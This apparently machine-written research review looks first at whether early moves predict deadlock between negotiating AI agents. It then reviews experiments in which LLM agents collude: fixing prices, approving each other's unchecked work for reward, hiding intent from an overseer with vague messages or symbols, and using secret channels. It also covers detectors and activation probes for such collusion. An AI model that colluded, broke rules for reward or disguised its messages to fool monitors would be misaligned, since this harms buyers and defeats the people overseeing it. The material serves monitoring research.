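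In one published example, the agents had ten rounds to divide $1,000. Each round of delay cost the second agent 10% and the first agent nothing. The first agent asked for $900 and wrote "Let's start fair." The second refused and proposed an even split. The first accepted, although it could have held out for more at no cost.

In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one product. Each knows what the product is worth to itself and, in some versions, what it is worth to the other. Either agent can leave the talks for an outside option worth the same to it as no deal. Some versions have no zone of possible agreement.

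Suppose a buyer's agent has just offered $5,000 in round four. The predictor must predict whether the seller's agent will accept and, if it refuses, what price it will ask for next. Shapira and colleagues count leaving the talks as a refusal. They score predictions of acceptance by AUROC and predictions of the next price by the share of variance explained.

### Training on models, testing on student-built agents

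The training data come from more than 60,000 games between 13 language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, all released by early 2025. Every model received the same system prompt, so the agents differed only in the underlying model.

The test data come from a university hackathon in December 2025, where 34 student teams built agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its cheaper variant, Flash-Lite. These agents differed in their prompts, control code and fixed rules. The test is demanding because the predictor had to learn from differences between models and apply what it learned to differences between designs.

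Teams revised their entries between stages of the competition, and each version counts separately toward the total of 91 test agents. The results therefore provide less independent evidence than 91 unrelated designs would. The main results on accepting or refusing offers cover 72 agents in bargaining and 39 in negotiation.

### How the predictor works

The method turns each decision into one row of a table, in four steps:

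1. The researchers record the state of the game in 24 or 25 columns. These include the round number, the time limit, the current offer, and up to five previous offers and responses. They leave out any values that are private to either agent.
2. A sentence encoder turns the current round's messages into 384 numbers, which a standard compression method reduces to five.
3. A small language model, which the researchers call the Observer, reads the public state of the game and the conversation. Its prompt stops just where the agent's decision would appear. The researchers discard the Observer's answer and keep its hidden state, the numbers it computes internally while reading.
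4. A further set of columns marks which agent made the decision.

The rows go to TabPFN, a model trained in advance to fill in missing entries in tables. It receives up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 training models, with the answers included, and all the target agent's decisions from $K$ of its earlier games. It then predicts the answer for a new row. For example, if the agent usually refused 40% of the money in early rounds but accepted it near the deadline, those rows could change the forecast for a 40% offer in the last round. TabPFN adapts to a new agent through these extra rows, without retraining.

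For comparison, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the current game and the same $K$ earlier games and asked it to predict the decision directly.

### How well it predicted acceptance

Earlier games of the target agent improved predictions much more in bargaining, where agents divide money, than in negotiation, where they haggle over a price. In bargaining, the best version's AUROC rose from 0.666 with no earlier games to 0.754 with four and 0.831 with 16. In negotiation, the version that did best with 16 games scored 0.852, but it already scored 0.808 with none.

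With $K = 16$, adding the best Observer raised the predictor's AUROC by 4.0 percentage points in bargaining and 4.9 in negotiation. The predictor with the Observer also beat direct prompting by 6.1 and 6.7 points, but Gemini made those direct predictions with its reasoning switched off. In a trial with five agents per game, turning reasoning on raised Gemini's score at $K = 16$ from 0.733 to 0.806 in bargaining and lowered it from 0.720 to 0.642 in negotiation. The predictor with the Observer scored 0.881 and 0.750 on the same agents. More capable models have come out since, so direct prompting may now do better.

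The table shows the AUROC for different sets of inputs at $K = 16$, using Google's Gemma-2-2B as the Observer.

| Inputs | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Everything except the Observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Everything except the encoded messages | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Everything except the game features | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Game features and agent identity | 0.796 | 0.779 |
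| Encoded messages and agent identity | 0.583 | 0.621 |
| Observer and agent identity | 0.783 | 0.604 |
| Agent identity only | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A model using game features and the agent's identity, but no text, scored within about four or five points of the full model. In another comparison, which seems to omit identity too, game features alone scored 0.756 in bargaining and 0.827 in negotiation. The two comparisons give conflicting results on whether knowing the agent's identity helps in negotiation, and the paper doesn't explain why.

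The Observer's contribution also looks less consistent in the second comparison. Adding Gemma's hidden states to the game features improved the score by 3.7 points in bargaining but only 1.1 in negotiation. With Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as the Observer, the improvement was about one point in both games. The gain of about four points therefore depends on the choice of Observer and baseline.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from wording. The Observer reads the offers as well as the messages, and the researchers report no version in which it read only the numbers. The Observer may simply represent the state of the game in a form that TabPFN can use more easily. The weak results from the encoded messages don't show that the wording was uninformative, because the encoding reduced one round of conversation to five numbers and so had little chance to help.

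A predictor that knows only an agent's identity scores exactly 0.5 because the researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each agent, and identity can't help rank a single agent's decisions. Identity would help in a forecast across many agents, where the predictor could recognise those that rarely make deals.

### How well it predicted the next offer

Given 16 earlier games, the bargaining predictor explained 62% of the variance in the next offer without the Observer and about 67% with it. Using Gemma as the Observer reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473, or by 14%. In negotiation, game features and encoded messages explained 86% of the variance without the Observer, and adding it brought no clear improvement.

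These figures are medians across agents, because the predictions for a few agents were so far off that they would have dominated an average. Shapira and colleagues also left out first-round offers, since there was no earlier round to use as input, so the study can't show how predictable opening offers are.

### From the next move to the final outcome

Predicting an agent's next decision falls short of predicting deadlock. The test included decisions from every stage of the games, and late decisions may be easier to predict than early ones. The predictor was also given $K$ complete earlier games, which included the agent's behavior at the end of a game. An observer of two unfamiliar agents would have no such games, as with the predictor at $K = 0$.

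Predicting that an agent will refuse an offer amounts to predicting deadlock only when no further offer can follow. Three of the eight versions of the negotiation game in the hackathon had one round, so refusing the offer ended the talks. Separate scores for those games would have directly tested deadlock prediction, but the published results combine them with longer games.

In longer games, one could try to combine the chances of acceptance for each remaining offer. If $p_i$ is the chance that the agent receiving offer $i$ accepts it, and $n$ offers remain, then

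$$P(\text{no deal}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If each of six remaining offers has a 20% chance of acceptance, the talks fail with probability $0.8^6$, or about 26%. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same kind of calculation to track the probability that its trained agents have finished bargaining by each step.

The formula is exact only if each $p_i$ takes into account everything that happened before offer $i$, including the earlier refusals. A forecaster watching the opening can't know what those later chances will be, and using today's 20% for all of them can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all agents never accept and the other half accept each offer with a 40% chance. The first offer still has a 20% chance overall. But the probability of no deal is

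$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6^6 \approx 0.52$$

which is twice the earlier figure. Each refusal makes it more likely that the agent is one of the stubborn ones, so the chance of acceptance falls to 15% after one refusal and about 11% after two. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) derives a similar effect in theory, where a refusal narrows the range in which a player's private values can lie and so changes the chance that the player accepts the next offer.

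Some AI agents seem to be this stubborn. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) reports simulations in which GPT-5.2 kept repeating a single action in one configuration, while a DeepSeek model softened its position but never closed a deal. An observer who inferred a steady chance of agreement from the DeepSeek model's early softening would have wrongly expected deals.

Deadlines can cause the opposite error. If the first five offers each have a 10% chance of being accepted and the last has a 70% chance, the average is still 20%, but the talks fail only about 18% of the time. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) models talks in which only the proposer knows that the deadline has arrived. In one equilibrium, the proposer sometimes makes a better offer at that point to save the deal, and most agreements come just before the deadline.

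The negotiations still open in later rounds are also unusual, because the easy ones have already closed. In one set of TERMS-Bench games, Zhang and colleagues found that the scripted counterpart's average price in early rounds was nearly the same against all 13 models. By round nine the averages differed much more, partly because few negotiations were left and most of those were hard. A predictor trained mostly on early refusals could therefore misjudge later refusals.

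A more careful forecaster could simulate the rest of the negotiation many times. In each run, it would predict the next offer, randomly choose acceptance or refusal using the predicted probability, add the result to the history, and repeat until a deal or the deadline. The share of runs without a deal would be the predicted probability of deadlock. This method would allow the probability of acceptance to change from turn to turn, but errors could accumulate because each predicted offer becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

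The simulation would also need accurate probabilities, and AUROC doesn't measure their accuracy. Halving every predicted chance of acceptance leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. But with six offers left, halving the chance for each from 20% to 10% raises the predicted risk of deadlock from 26% to 53%.

It might be simpler to predict the outcome directly than to predict each move. One could give the same table model only the rows from the first two rounds and train it to predict whether each game ended in a deal.

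### What an outcome predictor has to beat

However it works, a predictor that uses the wording of an opening should do better than simple forecasts that don't need the wording.

One such forecast would use the offers alone, including the gap between them and how fast it closes. Opening offers shaped the final terms in the study by Cosentino and colleagues, but how informative they are may depend on the setting. In *GLEE*, Shapira and colleagues also had people bargain against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The correlation between the agent's first offer and its final payoff was 0.63 when the agent opened, but only 0.18 when the person did.

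The forecast should also keep the two sides' moves separate. In the human house negotiations, Heddaya and colleagues found that the buyer's bargaining moves predicted the price better than the seller's, especially around the middle of the conversation.

Another baseline would use only the identity of the two models. In TERMS-Bench, several measures of bargaining behaviour varied two to eight times as much between agents as they did for the same agent across different kinds of counterpart. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, also reports substantial differences between seven models, based on more than 200,000 decisions in strategic games. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest models accounted for nearly all the failures, so a forecaster could have identified most of the risk without reading a message.

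This baseline needs the identities of both agents, because an agent's results depend on its opponent. In the GLEE bargaining games, Mistral Large ranked 11th of the 13 models as the opening player, yet it earned more than any other opening player against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A forecaster can also predict a great deal from the scenario itself, which includes the time limit, the stakes, and whatever the forecaster knows about each side's values. In the written chats that Chawla and colleagues studied, using the buyer's private target price as the forecast came within 10% of the final price in 49% of cases, before any messages were sent. In the GLEE negotiation games, the right result was a mutually beneficial deal when one was possible and no deal otherwise. The share of talks that reached it differed by about 19 percentage points between the best and worst market conditions.

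*GLEE* (Shapira et al.) used only the scenario and the agents' identities to predict whether a negotiation would end with the right result. A simple linear model had a typical error of 0.333 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more complex models did almost no better. Always guessing the average would give the same error if 87% of negotiations ended correctly, so this result may not be impressive. Still, the same inputs could be used to predict deadlock directly, and adding the first offers would give a stronger baseline. Wording would count as an early signal only if it improved on that baseline for agents the predictor had never seen.

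## How collusion between AI agents starts

When competing sellers' agents can message each other, collusion may begin with an open proposal, which a monitor could read before any agent acts on it. Without messages, a monitor sees only prices, and sellers may ask high prices at first whether or not they later collude. Forecasting collusion requires experiments that show both what the agents did in the first rounds and how the market ended up.

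### Sellers who can message each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five AI agents as buyers and five as sellers. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post one price, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Sellers could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it at the start of the next round. The instructions didn't suggest using the messages to collude.

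This delay limits how early an agreement can form. If a seller proposes a price floor in round one, the others can agree to it in round two, and the proposer finds out in round three. In one published message from the first round, a seller wrote "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now" and discouraged the others from undercutting. But that seller mentioned a directive from its chief executive in its notes, so the message seems to come from sessions in which the researchers had threatened to decommission agents with poor profit margins. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how often the first proposal came in round one.

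The LessWrong post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes similar auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds, in which agents could message each other or stay silent. Some agents also made proposals at the start. One running on DeepSeek R1 proposed a minimum price of $110 for the first round, and one running on Gemini 2.5 Pro called for a high price floor "from the start". OpenAI's o3 model read the record of each game and scored it out of 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

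Both of those early proposals come from games that scored 10. They show that a collusive game can open with a proposal, but not how many other games opened with a proposal that the rival sellers ignored. If many did, an alarm triggered by the first proposal would often be false. The post also doesn't give the usual timing of the first proposal.

Some of the agreements that o3 flagged were between a seller and a buyer. In games where sellers couldn't message each other, a seller running on Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that their trade would clear at the midpoint of 52. Agreeing on 52 would be a normal deal in ordinary bargaining, but here it bypassed a sealed auction and could take a sale away from rival sellers. A forecaster therefore needs to know the rules of the market as well as the agents' roles.

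Agrawal and colleagues tracked coordination round by round. A language model scored each seller from 1 to 4 based on the seller's private reasoning and notes, without seeing the messages. The scores therefore reflect what an operator with access to the notes could have detected. Someone who read only the messages might have detected more or less.

Sellers who could communicate had higher coordination scores and on average kept their asks above $90 throughout. Sellers who couldn't communicate stopped asking for more than the competitive price after about ten rounds. High prices in the first few rounds therefore didn't reliably predict high prices later. The researchers had set every seller's initial ask at random between $95 and $100, because they had noticed that the first prices varied widely and could strongly influence the rest of a session. This suggests that freely chosen opening prices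 would help predict later behavior, but the experiment couldn't measure how much.

Sellers whose instructions included a threat of decommissioning had very high coordination scores from the first round, and their trades averaged $96.26, compared with $90.52 for sellers without the threat. Someone who knew about the threat could have predicted high prices before reading any messages.

These high prices didn't bring higher profits. Total profit averaged 378 with the threat and 451 without it, although the margins of error overlap widely. In one published example, the sellers were still asking more than $96 in round ten, and no one was trading. The sellers had colluded with each other and deadlocked with the buyers, so an early refusal to lower a price might be a sign of either failure.

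Agents may also write differently if they know that someone is reading their messages. In other sessions, the researchers warned sellers that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded, and an AI overseer scored their messages every round. One seller planned to find out what the others were thinking "without signaling collusion or price fixing". In its message, it wished them luck and asked whether anyone was seeing strong interest from buyers. A monitor trained on messages from sellers with no overseer would probably classify that opening as harmless.

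Other supervised sellers discussed prices openly at first. When the overseer detected this, the system limited their messages to five characters. Some then sent symbols such as "~" or "↓", or just the word "wait". Their first messages were much easier to interpret than their later ones, so in this case it would have helped to read the exchange early.

An agent may also reveal its intentions by choosing to use a secret channel, before it writes anything there. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret collusion tools in a game of deception and a game about managing shared resources. The agents used the tools when this gave them an advantage, even though the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others. An operator could easily log this choice, but only for channels it knows about.

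### Sellers who see only prices

Agents that can't write to each other can still respond to each other's prices. In the standard experiment, each agent sets a price every round, then learns how much it sold and what its rivals charged. It doesn't know how demand depends on prices. Economists compare the results with the competitive price, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit.

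In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran pairs of GPT-4 agents in this set-up for 300 rounds. Prices ended above the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents to collude. The researchers searched the private plans that the agents wrote each round for mentions of price wars, and most of the sentences they found were about avoiding one. Garra (2026) describes these results and repeats part of the experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

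To test whether this worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the simulations again. Prices were significantly higher than before. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text directly. But the plans were private, so only someone with access to the agents' notes could use them to predict collusion.

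Public prices might contain a signal too. Fish and colleagues estimated the equation

$$p_i^t = \alpha_i + \gamma\, p_i^{t-1} + \delta\, p_j^{t-1} + \varepsilon_i^t$$

where $p_i^t$ is an agent's price in round $t$, $p_j^{t-1}$ is its rival's price in the previous round, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for that agent in that run, and $\varepsilon_i^t$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. If $\delta$ is positive, the agent follows its rival's price up and down, which rewards high prices and punishes cuts. If $\gamma$ is positive, its price changes gradually, so a punishment lasts for several rounds. Both were positive. An observer could estimate them from public prices, but would need far more than two or three rounds. An agent might also follow its rival's price out of simple imitation, with no intention of punishing anyone.

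The agents' instructions also helped predict the outcome. A cautious prompt emphasised protecting profitability, while an exploratory prompt pointed out that undercutting a rival could increase sales. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the cautious prompt and 29% with the exploratory one. With 21 runs of each, a forecaster who predicted above-competitive prices only for the cautious prompt would have been right in about 31 of the 42 runs without seeing any prices.

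*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first rounds in more detail. Its agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Over ten runs, pairs settled at an average price of $1.80. The researchers counted prices as settled once they had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Pairs met this criterion after 195 rounds on average, so the stable period began around round 95.

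In the run described most fully, prices fluctuated for about 75 rounds. One agent opened at $5.00 and then moved between $2.50 and $2.00. The other opened at $1.80 and stayed between $1.80 and $2.00. Both ended close to $1.79. The second agent's opening price predicted the final price almost exactly and the first agent's was nearly three times too high, but an observer had no way of knowing which to use.

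Signs of the outcome appeared earlier in the agents' reasoning. By round 16, one agent was writing about avoiding a "ruinous price war". But the same worry appeared in groups that failed to collude. When Keppo and colleagues had five agents compete, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, even though one agent wrote that undercutting could start an unsustainable price war.

Prices can also settle much faster. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds, using cheap models from four companies. In most types of market, the runs that settled did so within the first 30 rounds. Lee measured collusion by

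$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi_M$ the profit at the monopoly price. The score is 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits. When all four sellers used the same model, it averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT score was negative mainly because prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

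Opening prices identified some of the models but didn't always predict the outcome. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Of the 20 markets with four Gemini agents, 16 ended near monopoly profits. In the other four, prices stayed at 3.00 and the agents earned less than half the competitive profit. Since all 20 markets had identical opening prices, a forecast based on those prices would have had an AUROC of 0.5.

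Lee checked how well collusion in the middle of a run (rounds 51 to 100) predicted collusion at its end (rounds 151 to 200). The rank correlation was between 0.54 and 0.98, depending on the models. But many of the markets had already settled by round 51, so the correlation mostly measures how stable the outcomes were. The markets with four DeepSeek agents would be better for testing a forecast from the first five rounds, because the agents' opening prices varied and half of those markets ended near the competitive level.

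Lee also counted words in the agents' private notes. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude agents in 4%, yet Claude markets were far more collusive. Comparing word counts across different models could therefore be misleading. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Fish and colleagues, which compared the same agent with and without the worry about price wars.

These counts cover all 200 rounds, but most of the collusive markets had settled by round 30. The counts therefore mostly describe how agents write once collusion has begun, and they can't show whether the same words predict it. A forecaster would have to count only the words agents wrote before prices settled. The agents' own labels were also unreliable. DeepSeek agents called their final price tacit collusion whether it was high or close to the competitive level.

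### Differences between the sellers

In theory, collusion is harder to sustain when the sellers differ. Suppose two sellers keep their prices high until one of them undercuts, after which both compete forever. Each earns $\pi_C$ per round while they collude and $\pi_N$ while they compete, and a seller that undercuts earns $\pi_D$ in that round. If a seller values the next round's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of this round's, it will keep colluding only if

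$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{\pi_D - \pi_N}$$

For example, if colluding earns 10, undercutting 15 and competing 5, then $\delta$ must be at least 0.5. A seller that cares only about the current round has $\delta = 0$ and will always undercut.

If the rival notices a price cut only with probability $\rho$, the condition becomes

$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{\pi_D - \pi_C + \rho(\pi_C - \pi_N)}$$

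With the same profits and $\rho = 0.2$, the threshold rises to about 0.83. Agents therefore need to be more patient to collude when one can't see what the other is charging.

Keppo and colleagues tested both predictions. They told some agents to pursue only immediate profit and hid the rival's past prices from other agents. They also paired language-model agents with Q-learning programs, older pricing software that learns by trial and error.

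| Pair of sellers | Average final price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | $1.62 | 10% |
| One agent can't see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |

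Prices never settled in the pairs with Q-learning programs, so the figures for those pairs are the lower of the two prices in round 1,000. A difference in model size barely lowered the price, but pairs of different-sized models took 458 rounds to meet the researchers' test for settled prices, compared with 195 for two equal agents. In the run the researchers describe, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it.

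With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, the effects were smaller relative to the baseline. Two patient agents ended with prices 57% above the competitive price, compared with 36% for a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one and 42% for a pair with unequal data. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices much more, bringing two patient agents to 29% below the competitive price. A similar warning in Garra's experiment lowered prices but did not eliminate collusion.

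Keppo and colleagues also report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all three percentages against the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers, using the same demand formula and parameters. The four sellers' prices were about 23% above that, roughly the same markup as with two sellers. Extra sellers made it harder for prices to settle, but the evidence that they brought prices closer to the competitive level is weaker than it looks from the reported percentages.

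Using models from different companies isn't a reliable safeguard either. The average collusion score in Lee's study was 0.31 for mixed markets and 0.40 for markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market with two Gemini agents and two Claude agents scored 0.92, the highest of any combination, while one with an agent from each of the four companies scored 0.02. Only 11 of 100 runs that included GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them.

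Knowing which models were competing would therefore give a forecaster a useful baseline. The forecaster would need separate estimates for different combinations of models, and Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as companies release new versions.

### Three routes to collusion

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies pairs of agents that approve each other's unverified work. The agents aren't bargaining, since they exchange no offers and gain from the same outcome. But the experiment distinguishes ways of starting to collude that could also occur between sellers.

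According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, each pair worked through ten tasks, such as testing code or querying a database, and judged each other's results. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after checking the complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send only 200 characters per message and 1,000 per task, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. But agents earned points for correct verdicts, and most of the work was correct, so they usually gained by approving it. Across ten models, both agents approved each other's work in 66% of tasks, and they colluded in 94% of the ten-task sequences.

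The newspaper describes three routes and gives the share for one model in each case:

- **Open agreement:** the agents agree in the chat that both will approve. This happened in 90% of trials with Gemini-3.7-Flash.
- **Following a partner's first breach:** one agent breaks the rule and earns the reward, and the other then does the same. GPT-5.6-Luna took this route in 62.5% of cases.
- **Silent parallel choice:** both agents decide independently to ignore the rule. This accounted for 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6.

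How much warning a monitor gets depends on how the collusion starts. If the agents agree openly, the agreement appears in the chat before the verdicts. If one agent follows the other, its partner's earlier first approval is visible in the record. If both decide silently, the messages may contain no warning, though the agents' private reasoning may. For example, an agent running on Qwen-3.8-27B wrote that the instructions required a rejection but that it would approve to maximise its gain.

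Shi and colleagues also devised the test for open agreement that *Sticky Collusion* used, in which an unanswered proposal doesn't count. When a Gemini agent in that study suggested approving "if our conclusions seem reasonable" and asked, "Sound good?", its message was only a proposal until the partner agreed.

By the same standard, the call to "hold firm" in the metals auction was a proposal, because no other seller had replied. In the LessWrong auctions, an agent accepted a proposal when it wrote "Agree with S3" and repeated a minimum price of $45.

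*Sticky Collusion* applied the test to the messages from the first task in which both agents approved. A live monitor couldn't do this, because that task can't be identified in advance. It could run the test on every task, but a monitor that relied on open agreements would still have missed 36 of the 45 cases. Open agreements started 5 of 15 cases with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 4 of 15 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none of 15 with GPT-6-Luna.

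The first task also revealed little, because new agents normally followed the rule and rejected the work. *Sticky Collusion* counted collusion as established at a pair's second joint approval. Its published rates imply that this happened, on average, at about the sixth task with GPT-6-Luna, the third with DeepSeek and the seventh with Gemini. These averages exclude pairs that took more than ten tasks.

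### Why the start matters

An early warning is more useful if established collusion is hard to stop. *Sticky Collusion* tested whether it is by saving each pair's history at the second joint approval and resuming from that point several times, with one change each time.

When the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, both still approved in 56% of tasks with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. Pairs that had never received rewards didn't collude, so the reward was necessary for collusion to start. A penalty of 10 points for each unverified approval had no significant effect. An auditor's message naming the violation reduced joint approvals to 19% with GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% with DeepSeek and 86% with Gemini.

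Replacing one of the agents stopped the collusion only when there was no reward. Without a reward, the new agent always rejected the work, though its partner often kept approving it. When rewards continued, collusion resumed within five tasks in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. With Gemini, collusion resumed in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new.

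Erasing both agents' memory ended collusion in every case, as did removing the message limit so that the agents could send complete logs. Without the limit, the agents wrongly approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

Collusion lasted after the reward stopped, whether it had begun openly or silently. But when the researchers deleted the past chat, joint approvals stayed at 96% in Gemini pairs that had begun with an open agreement and fell to 22% in the other Gemini pairs. The openly colluding pairs may have repeated their agreement elsewhere in their records, for example in the reasons for their verdicts. The finding is tentative because only five Gemini pairs colluded openly, but it suggests that knowing how collusion began could help an operator decide what to erase.

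All of this comes from one game. *Sticky Collusion* also tested a price-setting market and a double auction, but new agents there didn't compete by default, so there was no way to tell continued collusion from their usual behavior. Forecasting would have the same problem, because if agents keep prices high from the first round, there is no earlier period to use for prediction.

### What people write when they fix prices

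*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) describes a similar experiment with people, comparing price-setting markets with and without chat. Talking increased profits whatever the number of sellers, and the gain was largest in medium-sized groups. The AI sellers in the metals auction asked for higher prices when they could talk, but their average profit was 451, compared with 613 when they couldn't. The margins of error overlap, so talking may not have reduced their profits, but there is no sign that it increased them as it did for people.

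The human groups also kept colluding after the researchers switched off the chat, so anyone who started monitoring then would have found high prices but no messages to explain them.

People used the chat to coordinate prices and to settle conflicts. They could complain that a rival had broken a deal only if they already had one. A model trained on entire conversations could learn to predict collusion from these complaints, even though they appear only after collusion has begun. Limiting the model to the opening messages would avoid this mistake.

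*How Communication Makes the Difference Between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2023) uses machine learning to distinguish open price fixing from more indirect messages. Participants who faced sanctions for price fixing were less likely to discuss it openly and more likely to hint at it. The hints didn't raise prices and may have lowered them, so among people an explicit proposal was more worrying than a hint.

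Similarly, the AI sellers under supervision sent vaguer messages, and their trades averaged $86.24, about $4 less than without an overseer. But when the sellers faced both an overseer and the threat of decommissioning, the average was $96.16, almost the same as with the threat alone. A monitor therefore can't rule out that AI sellers who only hint at collusion will keep prices high.

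## Testing a collusion detector before the outcome is known

To test whether openings predict collusion, researchers must first decide which negotiations were collusive. Suppose one seller's agent proposes to a rival's agent that both quote 98, the rival agrees, and both quote that price. A third seller offers 85 and makes the sale, as it would have if the other two had never spoken. The two agents attempted to collude and carried out their plan, but the buyer lost nothing.

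### Attempt, success or harm

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure the harm. Their agents work as a team to schedule hospital patients, share out software tasks or arrange meetings. Every joint choice $x$ has a score $F(x)$ for the whole team, and $x^*$ is the best joint choice. The loss is

$$\Delta = F(x^*) - F(x)$$

A subgroup counts as collusive if its choices leave the team's result at least a set amount below the best possible one. When the best possible result can't be worked out, the researchers use what the same agents achieve without collusion as the baseline.

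Clumsy agents also lose value, so the researchers check whether the subgroup's members or the outsiders lost more. An agent's regret is how much more it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The subgroup's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. If outsiders each missed out on 4 points and members on 1, the advantage is 3.

Price fixing needs a different $F$, the buyer's own gain. If a seller has costs of 80 and the buyer will pay up to 100, raising the price from 81 to 98 cuts the buyer's gain from 19 to 2. Their combined gain stays at 20, so a measure based on it would show no loss.

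Labels based on messages can differ from labels based on harm. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting that they misuse it, and had GPT-5.4 rate the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the average rating rose by 0.51 points, a clear increase. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no change. Some agents planned to collude but didn't act on the plan.

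The harm also depended on who took part. In the hospital, agents told to sabotage the team did the most damage when their group included the agent that controlled supplies. Two equally incriminating openings could therefore lead to very different losses. Attempts are probably the best label for an early warning, because whether they succeed depends partly on agents who may not have spoken yet. Harm is still worth recording because it shows which attempts mattered.

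### Near-perfect scores from activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's hidden states instead of the words it writes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes. In its main part, four agents discuss one of 50 scenarios and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents have instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning.

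The probe gives each agent a score, and a further rule combines the four scores. One rule takes the highest. Another ranks the scores from $s_1$ down to $s_4$ and calculates

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - \frac{s_3 + s_4}{2}$$

which is large when two agents stand out from the others. Scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0 give 1.9.

All four models tested reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees. Agents can also coordinate in wording that text monitors miss. In a test of this, the best method for each model still reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00.

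Collusion was harder to detect in six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is uncertain because the six tasks had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%. A detector with no false alarms in those runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

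The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues trained probes on the committees, then tested them on pairs of agents that approved each other's unverified work, in a setup that followed the experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. A language model found collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds.

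*What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, by Mohsin and Rahman, reports a different result for episodes that Shi, Zhang and Yang had released. A probe again performed at chance, but a classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because these agents discussed their collusion openly. Both findings can be right, because the language model in the first study searched the agents' stated reasons and later reflections, and how openly agents collude depends on how they come to do it.

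### Committees designed to mislead a detector

In NARCBench, every colluder but no honest agent is instructed to collude, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent then decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman added groups that would expose a probe that did this. They reused the 50 scenarios with committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Selected agents received private instructions in the first, second or third of the four discussion rounds, and until then their input was the same as an honest agent's.

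| Type of committee | What the selected agents received | Episodes | All selected agents voted for the target |
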